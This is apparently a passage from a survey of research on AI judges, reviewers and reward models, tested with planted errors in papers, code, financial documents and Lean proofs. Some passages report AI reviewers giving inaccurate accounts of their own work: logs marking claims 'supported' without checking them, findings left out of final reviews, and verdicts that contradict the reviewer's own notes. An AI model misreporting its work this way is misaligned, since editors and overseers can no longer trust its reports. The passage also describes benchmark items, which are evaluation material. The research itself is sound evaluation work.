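An answer can quote a rule correctly and still be wrong because a newer rule has replaced it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice this. They took 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced, according to the publisher's official index. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the judge assessed an answer that cited one document. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, except for any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement.

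In some conditions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple program that looks up the record. The researchers then deleted half of the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. A judge could catch citations to these documents only by relying on the texts instead of the record.

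| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The texts were the same in both conditions, so the judges could catch most of these errors but stopped when a record supplied an answer. Gemma did no better than the lookup program, which by design catches none of the 24. Changing the wording from "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every judge but Gemma. It also brought back the false alarms the judges raised when they had no record.

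The judges had evidence against the official record, but they passed most of the outdated answers without reporting any problem. Deferring to an official record is often sensible, and Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges did it. In a later run, the researchers added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 documents, so it could apparently detect many of the conflicts but had no obvious place to report them earlier. The other judges rarely or never used the option.

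The study also checks that judges don't simply object to anything old. A catch counted only if the judge said the cited source had been replaced, and judges also saw each outdated answer with an earlier date, when it was still correct. In a pilot, a 32-billion-parameter open model flagged nearly every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if only catches were measured. The four main judges accepted nearly all of the earlier-dated answers.

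Even when the judges caught an outdated citation from the texts, they had not always worked carefully. The researchers included older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judges wrongly flagged some of these, and in every such case the two titles were almost identical. The judges may have treated this similarity as proof of replacement. They had only titles, dates and abstracts, which often gave them little else to use.

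### Ruling without the evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without the relevant evidence on 300 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. In one condition, judges received the evidence annotators had collected for the claim, mixed with passages written for other claims. In the other, they received only the passages for other claims, and the expected answer was that there was not enough information.

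This test used two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 as judges. The 9-billion-parameter version ruled on 203 claims with the evidence and still ruled on 43 without it. The 27-billion-parameter version ruled on 146 with the evidence and 21 without it. Without evidence, 27 of the smaller model's 43 rulings and 17 of the larger model's 21 matched the reference verdict, so a benchmark that scored only the verdicts would have marked them as correct.

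These rulings are not all guesses. The researchers had chosen passages on similar topics, so some may have been relevant to the claim, and the models may have known other answers from training. But 33 of the smaller model's 43 rulings matched the ones it gave with the full evidence. For those 33, about 16% of its 203 rulings, a correct verdict does not show that the model used the evidence it was given.

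The larger judge ruled less often without evidence, but it also declined more often when it had the evidence, and it got fewer claims right overall (156, against 186 for the smaller judge). In one case it would not confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage describing the sentence didn't name them. A judge that always declined to rule would score perfectly on the test without evidence, so a good score there is little sign of care unless the judge also rules correctly when it has the evidence. The reviewers in Alharbi's study failed a similar test by describing figures they had never received.

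Requiring quotations does not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which models propose quotations for or against a claim, a program confirms that the quotations are genuine, and another model decides what they show. The claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals was checked against passages meant for other claims, including one about a prank website called React 365. The models quoted that passage as evidence against the claim, and the procedure returned "refuted" based on a genuine but irrelevant quotation. Given the same passages, both single judges declined to rule.

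### Verdicts that contradict the notes

Some fact-checking judges behave like the reviewer that recorded the mismatch between 92% and 82% but still gave the paper a 7. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested four judges on 150 claims from the same collection of fact-checks, all labelled as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Their instructions included a long explanation of when to answer "conflicting", a rule against picking a side in such cases and three worked examples.

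Every judge still picked a side on at least a fifth of the claims. Xu then had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim, and they could see this list when they gave their verdicts.

| Judge | Picked a side, no list | Picked a side, after listing | Own list contained opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
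| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

The last column counts the verdicts that contradicted something the judge had just written down. In these cases the judge had typically listed two pieces of opposing evidence rather than just one. The list helped three of the four judges. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected 17 one-sided verdicts but also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more claims whose evidence pointed one way.

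Xu also asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence for each claim had two sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, quoting both sides each time. They rarely answered yes when the evidence pointed one way. (The question didn't work reliably enough on the other two judges.) Both models could therefore recognise most of the conflicts, but this doesn't prove they had noticed them when they gave the original verdicts.

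A good judge weighs the evidence, so ruling against some of it isn't always a fault. For example, one claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of older models answered "refuted", as many careful people would.

The labels don't settle such cases. Two people who independently reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu agreed on only ten, and they never agreed that a conflict should stand. The percentages therefore measure how often judges departed from the dataset's labels. Some of these departures may have been reasonable, but a judge that picks a side should still report the evidence against that side.

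Changing the notes tests more directly whether they influence a verdict. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a summary, a critique and suggestions for a paper before deciding whether to accept it. They then added a sentence favouring acceptance or rejection to one of these texts, or deleted the text, and asked for the decision again. If deleting the critique doesn't change the decision, the decision probably didn't depend on it. The researchers also had a judge rate how well each stage supported the next. The models' critiques and suggestions mostly fitted together, but they did not consistently support the final decision.

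The added sentences are a weak point in this design. A model that changes its decision after reading a sentence in favour of rejection may only be following a recommendation. Changing a fact in the critique, such as whether an experiment had a control group, would better test whether the model's decision depends on what it has found.

### Found but not reported

*ProReviewer* named 27% of the planted faults in the damaged papers from Dycke and Gurevych's dataset, and its log makes it possible to see where in the process it missed the rest. The system reads a paper one section at a time and records claims, questions and notes in the log. It marks each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and can change the status as it reads. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, or the system rejects it.

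Fang and colleagues had two people audit 120 points from these reviews. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Some of the unfaithful entries contained numbers from the wrong row or column of a table, and others gave explanations that weren't in the paper. For example, one entry attributed a method's modest savings in computation to a part of the model that the cited passage didn't discuss, and the review repeated this as a criticism. Comparing the review with the log alone would not have revealed the error.

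The researchers also examined 150 cases in which the review missed a planted fault, 50 for each of three types. In about half of the cases with an altered result, the system had not checked the altered number against the relevant table or figure. In one example, a changed table entry meant that the paper's method no longer beat a rival, but the system's log still listed the claimed improvement as supported. An editor reading the log would think the system had checked the claim against the table when it had not.

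Altered conclusions went missing at a later stage. In 44% of these cases, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review left it out in favour of other weaknesses. The reviews named 27% of the altered conclusions and missed 73%, so the share that the system found at some point is about

$$0.27 + 0.44 \times 0.73 \approx 0.59$$

With only 50 cases, this estimate could easily be ten points too high or too low. Even so, the system seems to have found about twice as many of these faults as it reported. Requiring the review to include every recorded inconsistency might recover the unreported ones, but more reading would not. The AI system that reviewed papers for AAAI's 2026 conference similarly loses findings between its stages.

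The training may have contributed to this. Fang and colleagues rewarded the model for valid actions, complete reviews, technical depth, references to specific parts of the paper, and an overall score close to the human average. None of these rewards depended on whether the model reported the most serious fault it had found.

### Counting the steps

GPT-5.5's results are a good argument against using these records to score a reviewer by the number of files it opens or scripts it runs. In a single call, with the 471-word prompt and no tools, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Skepthical, which costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper, caught 70.6% and 76.7%, which is not a significant difference. A strong model may find a wrong total just by reading a table that a weaker model has to write a program to add up.

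The simpler method did have a drawback, because 17% of GPT-5.5's reports on the clean astrophysics papers were false, and 21% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues add that anyone can inspect and rerun Skepthical's checks, while nobody can see how a model in a single call reached its answer. This argument is strong for numbers, where Skepthical's numerical component identified 27 of the 36 errors that the system caught in astrophysics. It is weaker for mathematics, where the specialised component identified only 7 of 31. Models reading the paper found most of the others, and their reading is no easier to inspect than GPT-5.5's.

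Counting steps would also reward the wrong behaviour. Claude Code's 21 scripts were spread over 60 reviews, so at least 39 reviews had no such script, however many steps the agent took on average. If developers trained reviewers to produce more log entries, they could expect more entries marked "supported", whether or not the model had compared anything.

A reviewer's written reasoning can also mislead by leaving out what influenced the verdict, as it apparently did when Gupta and colleagues told judges what their scores would lead to. Xu tried to avoid relying on this reasoning by measuring the probability one model assigned to each possible verdict as it answered. The model assigned almost all of the probability to the verdict it gave. On the 57 claims labelled as conflicting where it picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely continuations, because the model had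 already reached an answer in its earlier reasoning.

Records of actions are most reliable when they show that a check didn't happen. Claude Code's logs prove that it never opened the sources whose contents it was judging, though they can't prove that it understood the papers it did read. An editor who knows the sources weren't opened can treat its comments on citations as recollections and look up the sources before acting on them.

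## Planted mistakes in code, proofs and financial reports

Researchers who plant a fault in code, formal mathematics or accounts can often prove that it is one. Some faults in these fields don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a failed test, a step that a proof checker rejects, or a column of figures that doesn't add up to the printed total. A programmer who doubts a reviewer's comment can often run the program to check it, whereas an editor who doubts a comment on a paper's reasoning usually has to ask another expert.

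### Mutation testing

Programmers already plant faults in code to check how well their tests catch them. In mutation testing, a tool creates faulty versions of a program, called mutants, by making small changes to it, then runs the program's tests on each mutant. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails on it. *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation* (2025) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that the tests kill, so the score is a detection rate for tests.

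Suppose a shop uses this function:

```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    """Orders of £50 or more are delivered free."""
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A mutant replaces `>=` with `>`, so delivery for an order of exactly £50 now costs £5. Tests with £20 and £80 orders pass on both versions, so the mutant survives them. A test with a £50 order passes on the original but fails on the mutant.

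The same two versions can test an AI reviewer. A researcher gives it the mutant and counts a detection if the review reports the wrong charge at £50. The original is the clean copy. The £50 test, which the reviewer doesn't see, proves that the fault is real, but only when combined with the description in the second line. Without that description, charging for a £50 order could be the shop's policy.

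Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so a reviewer is right to pass them. If all totals are whole pounds, for example, `total > 49` does the same as `total >= 50`. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) therefore doesn't count these equivalent mutants as useful. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning programs, measures the effect of each change, and labels changes with no effect as decoys. A model that repairs only decoys fails the check, even if the program's results recover.

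### CriticGPT

To train an AI reviewer, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review and were supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug, so the known bugs made the ratings more reliable. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

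Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews.

Critics that caught more bugs also tended to report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but longer critiques were more likely to contain both the planted bug and a false one. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

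CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other contractors read the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors who re-rated such answers without a critique lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the gap still suggests that the first raters had missed real faults.

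The programs were short, with no other files to consult, and the planted bugs differed from those that ChatGPT produced naturally. OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole project and run its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities.

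That reviewer deliberately leaves some suspicions out. If $p$ is the probability that a finding is correct, Trębacz and colleagues value reporting it at

$$p \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose an unreported bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Reporting is then worthwhile if $p$, the probability that the bug is real, is above about 21%. If a false alarm instead wastes an hour because somebody tries to fix working code, the threshold rises to about 54%. A reviewer with the higher threshold would not report a bug to which it assigned a 40% probability, and a planted-error test would record a miss even though the reviewer had looked in the right place.

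### Bugs from project histories

Large software projects keep a record of every change, so after a bug has been fixed, researchers can trace it to the change that introduced it. They then give an AI reviewer that change as it stood at the time. Three benchmarks from late 2026 use this method.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on 174 bugs from 11 Python projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, built from 1,000 bugs in open-source projects and 800 in one company's private code. Human reviewers had caught about half of the open-source bugs before the code was merged, and the rest were found afterwards. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a set of 265 security flaws from projects such as Firefox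 and OpenSSL.

| Benchmark | Best single result | Evidence on unwanted comments |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | GPT-5-mini with self-review, 33.7% | Share of comments that AI judges found useful |
| CRBugBench, open-source part | Claude Opus 5, 71.9% in its first five comments | Number of comments only |
| SecPRBench | Grok 4.6, 78.1% | Whether the reviewer still reports the flaw after its repair |

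SecPRBench has the firmest ground truth. For most flaws, the researchers ran the same attack on the program before the change, after the change and after the repair, and required the attack to work only on the middle version. Mechanical checks, mainly of this kind, settled 217 of the 265 cases, and people judged the other 48.

The best scores on CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench differ widely, mainly because they come from different models and different mixes of bugs. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that the original reviewers had missed, close to its 33.7% on CR-Bench-v2. The match is partly luck, since the set-ups differ, but it gives no reason to think one benchmark is twice as hard as the other.

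On CRBugBench, the detection rate rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, which is about five months newer. Much of the gain came from longer reviews, as Opus 4.6 wrote just over two comments per change and Opus 5 wrote about six. When only the first comment was counted, the rate rose from 36.2% to 42.3%. Opus 5's extra comments identified many real bugs, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the others were false alarms.

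Asking for more comments helped older models too. With a prompt that encouraged comprehensive reviews, Opus 4.8 found 64.1% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 58.3%. It read about as much text as before, so it had probably already detected some of the additional bugs without reporting them. But it also wrote more and may have reasoned more about the same code.

In CR-Bench-v2, Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how sensible its comments looked could easily choose one that misses most bugs.

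### The right file and the wrong fault

CRBugBench does not tell reviewers that each change contains a bug, so it measures diligence as well as ability. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opening the file is weak evidence of diligence by itself, because the change under review usually leads the reviewer directly to it.

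The reviewers spent only 8% of their steps running code and 75% reading and searching. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was meant to do. Opus 5 did better on a change to the video downloader yt-dlp. It fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages.

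SecPRBench shows why the location of a comment is a poor measure of success. In 68% of misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different fault. In the file-transfer program curl, for example, a nine-line change left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight models commented on the file, but four said the program failed to release the memory.

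A score based on location alone would have credited the reviewers with finding the flaw in about three in four of the repaired changes, where it no longer existed. The judge never gave that credit. Reviewers that had understood the flaw were also more likely to report nothing after the repair. When a model's only comment had correctly identified the flaw, the model reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when its only comment had been wrong.

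The review procedure affected detection rates here too, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI's security add-on lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

### Local bugs and scattered ones

A mutation usually changes one line, and reviewers find such faults more easily. On CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 2.6 times higher for bugs visible in the change itself than for those that required knowing other files or running the program. On SecPRBench, the models together found about 70% of flaws confined to one file and under 40% of those spread over five or more.

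This may help explain why CRBugBench scores fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for a fifth of the drop. Another possible cause is that the models had been trained on some of the open-source projects, including later fixes, but can't have been trained on the private code. SecPRBench doesn't clearly support this explanation, because models did about as well on flaws fixed after their training ended as on earlier ones.

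Bugs taken from project histories are a biased sample too, because they include only bugs that somebody found. CR-Bench-v2 narrows the sample further by using a language model to discard bugs that a reader couldn't infer from the code change.

### Complaints about correct code

None of these three benchmarks measures how often reviewers raise false alarms on bug-free changes. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) did something similar with over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each solution met its task description.

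The models often rejected correct solutions, and more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by contrast, longer instructions reduced false alarms. Those instructions told the reviewer what to check, whereas asking for a repair may suggest that something is wrong.

Jin and Chen use the unnecessary repairs to check the model's complaints, running both the original program and the "corrected" version through tests. If the original passes, the complaint is suspect, and if the corrected version fails, following the advice would have broken the program.

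*CIVER* (Song, Haque et al., 2026) applies the matched-pair idea to individual comments. A valid complaint about a missing safety check should no longer apply once the check is added, but it should still apply after a change to an unrelated function. The system distinguished faulty code from its repaired version with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Adding reviewers does not replace running the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

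### When faulty code passes its tests

A failed test is strong evidence of a fault if the test is correct, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the code has none. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in recent changes to three scientific and data-analysis projects. The existing tests caught 58.6% of the faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas.

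Models can also target gaps in the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave models a task, its solution and its tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass. For the delivery function, a model given only the £20 and £80 tests could write `>`. Bugs like this are good for testing a reviewer because running the existing tests won't find them.

An AI reviewer could write tests, but it may base them on the faulty code. In 92 of the 145 changes in the regression-testing study, at least one planted fault led a model to write a test that enforced the fault. One fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the program crashed when it should have run normally. The generated test required the crash, so it passed on the faulty program and would have failed after a repair.

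A log of that session would show a reviewer writing a test, running it and getting a pass. A researcher can tell whether the test checked anything by also running it on the clean copy. A useful test passes on the clean copy and fails on the faulty one.

### Errors in financial documents

Financial documents contain both figures that a reader can recompute and wording that takes expertise to judge. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, mostly in Chinese and all published after February 2025. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, has three levels of error. General errors include impossible dates such as 31 April, financial-knowledge errors include the wrong term for a ratio, and reasoning errors include a claim of 10.9% growth above a table showing 5.7%.

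GPT-4o wrote and filtered the errors, and five experts made the final selection. A reviewer had to quote the faulty sentence and identify the type of error. GPT-4o had the best overall score of the models the researchers tested in May 2025.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: detection rate | GPT-4o: precision | Humans: detection rate | Humans: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
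| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o caught more errors than people did at every level, but most of its error reports were wrong. It flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for that year, perhaps because its training data ended earlier. Some of its other mistakes were less serious. For example, it noticed a problem with waste measured in "square meters per day" but called it a formatting error instead of a wrong unit, which counted as a failure.

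The scores are old, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on errors it wrote itself. The effect of reasoning is probably more relevant to current models. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had an F1 score of 40.0 when it reasoned before answering and 17.4 when it didn't. Scores were also lower on long documents. The best score was about 60 for short industry reports and under 17 for company bylaws and prospectuses.

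He and colleagues left out balance sheets and income statements. Errors in these statements often come from the underlying records, and checking them can require years of past data. If a company records a sale that never happened, the total will still add up, so recomputing it shows only that the document is internally consistent.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement means what its author intended. For example, any claim about all whole numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 can be proved, because there are no such numbers.

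When models translate mathematics into Lean, they often produce statements that are well formed but not faithful to the original. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of a GPT-5.2 agent on 227 graduate-level statements. Lean accepted the agent's formal versions as well formed in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% were faithful.

ProofPatch helps reviewers by changing a statement and testing the result in Lean. For example, $n - m + m = n$ holds for natural numbers with $m \le n$. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $0 - 1 = 0$. If the tool drops the condition, it finds a counterexample at $n = 0$ and $m = 1$, where the left side is 1, so the condition is necessary. If the original proof still works without a condition, the condition was never needed, and the reviewer should ask why it is there. The tool also looks for counterexamples to the original statement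 and for conditions that contradict each other.

Che and colleagues compared this evidence with the verdicts of an AI judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. When only counterexamples and contradictory conditions counted, the tool flagged 47 statements, 45 of which had been labelled unfaithful. But it found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which can't be detected without reading the original wording.

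The judge, which did read the wording, found 87% of the unfaithful statements and judged 84.5% of all statements correctly. It did much worse on graduate-level statements, where only 40 of its 78 flags were correct. Adding Lean's evidence to its prompt barely changed its overall accuracy, because it had already flagged most of the same statements.

The judge passed seven of the 47 statements that the tool had flagged. Human labelers agreed with the tool on five of the seven. They marked the other two, both versions of a textbook exercise, as faithful. These were the tool's only apparent mistakes, but both statements are false when $n = 0$, a case that the reference version excludes.

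## Judge and reward-model benchmarks with independently known answers

Researchers can test a judge by showing it a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question, competition maths problem or programming puzzle and recording whether it picks the right one. These questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so biases in human preferences can't affect which answer is labelled correct.

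### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

*JudgeBench* builds its test in five steps. An example question, much easier than the real ones, is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 multiples of 3 and 16 multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

1. Collect. The researchers took difficult questions with known answers from existing test sets. They cover college-level knowledge, reasoning puzzles, maths and programming.

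2. Sample. GPT-4o answers each question several times. Suppose three of its answers to the example end in 67 and two end in 83, because they forgot to subtract the 16.

3. Grade. The test set's own checking program marks each answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, marks it too, and the researchers drop the answer if the two disagree. This removes right answers that the program rejected only for their format.

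4. Pair. The researchers discard questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the rest, they pair a right answer with a wrong one.

5. Judge. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks 67 both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time.

Both answers come from the same model, so their style gives little indication of which is correct. The wrong answers also tend to be plausible, since GPT-4o didn't reliably avoid them. The final set has 350 pairs.

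The order swap changes the score expected by chance. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. A judge that always picks the longer answer makes the same choice in both orders, so it scores about 50% if length is unrelated to correctness.

| Judge | Tested | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 2024 | Both | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, told to write its own answer first | 2024 | Both | 56.6% |
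| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Both | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | Both | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | Both | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | One | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | One | 93.1% |

The 2024 result, in which GPT-4o seemed to do little better than guess, became well known but is now out of date. The 2026 scores come from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which scored each pair in a single order, making the test easier. This makes little difference for GPT-6 Astra, because swapping the order changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs. It matters more for weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0% in one order, but it chose the same position in both orders on 99 of the 350 pairs.

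Label errors start to matter when judges score near the top of the scale. The labels in *JudgeBench* seem good. GPT-6 and a cheaper judge disagreed on 69 pairs, and in a human check GPT-6 was judged right on 57 of them and the cheaper judge on one. The labels were worse in HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the supplied evidence. GPT-6 appeared to make 32 errors in a sample of 240 answers, but only four remained after Li, Miao and colleagues corrected the labels.

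A score of 93% is also less impressive because the wrong answers come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *JudgeBench* includes a second set of pairs made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and on that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Models evidently find their own plausible mistakes especially hard to recognise. GPT-6 can recognise GPT-4o's mistakes, but developers in 2026 need judges that can assess the work of models like GPT-6.

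### Tests for reward models

A reward model scores each answer separately, so their order can't influence it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives it four answers to the same prompt. In most of the benchmark, only one of the four is right, and the reward model passes if it gives that one the highest score. Guessing therefore scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are real user questions that had not appeared in earlier tests.

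| Domain | Prompts | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether the answer is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote, followed by a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A rubric, followed by a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
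| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote and checked several right answers |

The ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones.

Some of these labels are more independent than others. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u", but the factuality labels depend on two language models, with only spot checks by people. If both models make the same factual error, a reward model that shares the error is marked correct.

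In 2025 the best average was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 79.5%. Precise instructions were the hardest domain, with a top score of 66.3%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in October 2026. Li, Miao and colleagues found 79% for a Skywork model of the same size and 75% for GPT-6, but they used only 100 prompts, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. The 87.6% and 79% scores may also be for different versions of the Skywork model, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen3.

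*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

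Each of the 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting). Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and guessing would score 50%. Tests determine which answer is right for code, known solutions for maths, and human fact-checking for chat. For safety, the right answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming.

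In 2024 the best reward model averaged 70.1% on *RM-Bench*. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2026 tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, GPT-6 scored 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 91.8% when the styles matched, so style hardly affected it. The Skywork model scored only 70.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, although it had done best on the *RewardBench 2* sample. But not every reward model has this weakness. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports 92.3% across *RM-Bench* for its Skywork model.

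### Finding the first wrong step

A judge can pick one of two answers without saying what is wrong with the other. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a model one step-by-step solution to a maths problem and asks it to identify the earliest wrong step, or to say that every step is correct.

One problem asks for a whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get $\cos 208^\circ$. It then claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which is false because, for example, $\cos 30^\circ$ is positive and $\cos 150^\circ$ is negative. The later steps follow from this claim and lead to $\cos 28^\circ$, but the correct value of $n$ is 152. The model gets credit only for naming the step with the false claim. The researchers ask for the earliest error because it is debatable whether a later step is wrong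 if it follows correctly from a false one.

The labels come from experts who checked correctness, not from raters stating a preference. At least three people with doctoral-level maths examined each of the 3,400 solutions, using a reference solution. If the first three disagreed, the researchers added up to two more annotators, and they discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to check.

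The score combines the accuracy on faulty solutions, $a$, with the accuracy on correct ones, $b$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A reviewer that passes every solution scores 0 because $a = 0$, and one that objects to every solution also scores 0. A reviewer could instead toss a coin to decide whether an eight-step solution has an error and, if it decides there is one, pick a step at random. It would get about 6% of the faulty solutions and 50% of the correct ones right, so it would score about 11%.

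GPT-4o averaged 61.9 on the benchmark, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. Most of the models specialised for scoring individual steps did worse, at 26.6 to 56.5. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current leading models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark for specialised step-scoring models, and reports a 9.2% improvement over ordinary supervised training.

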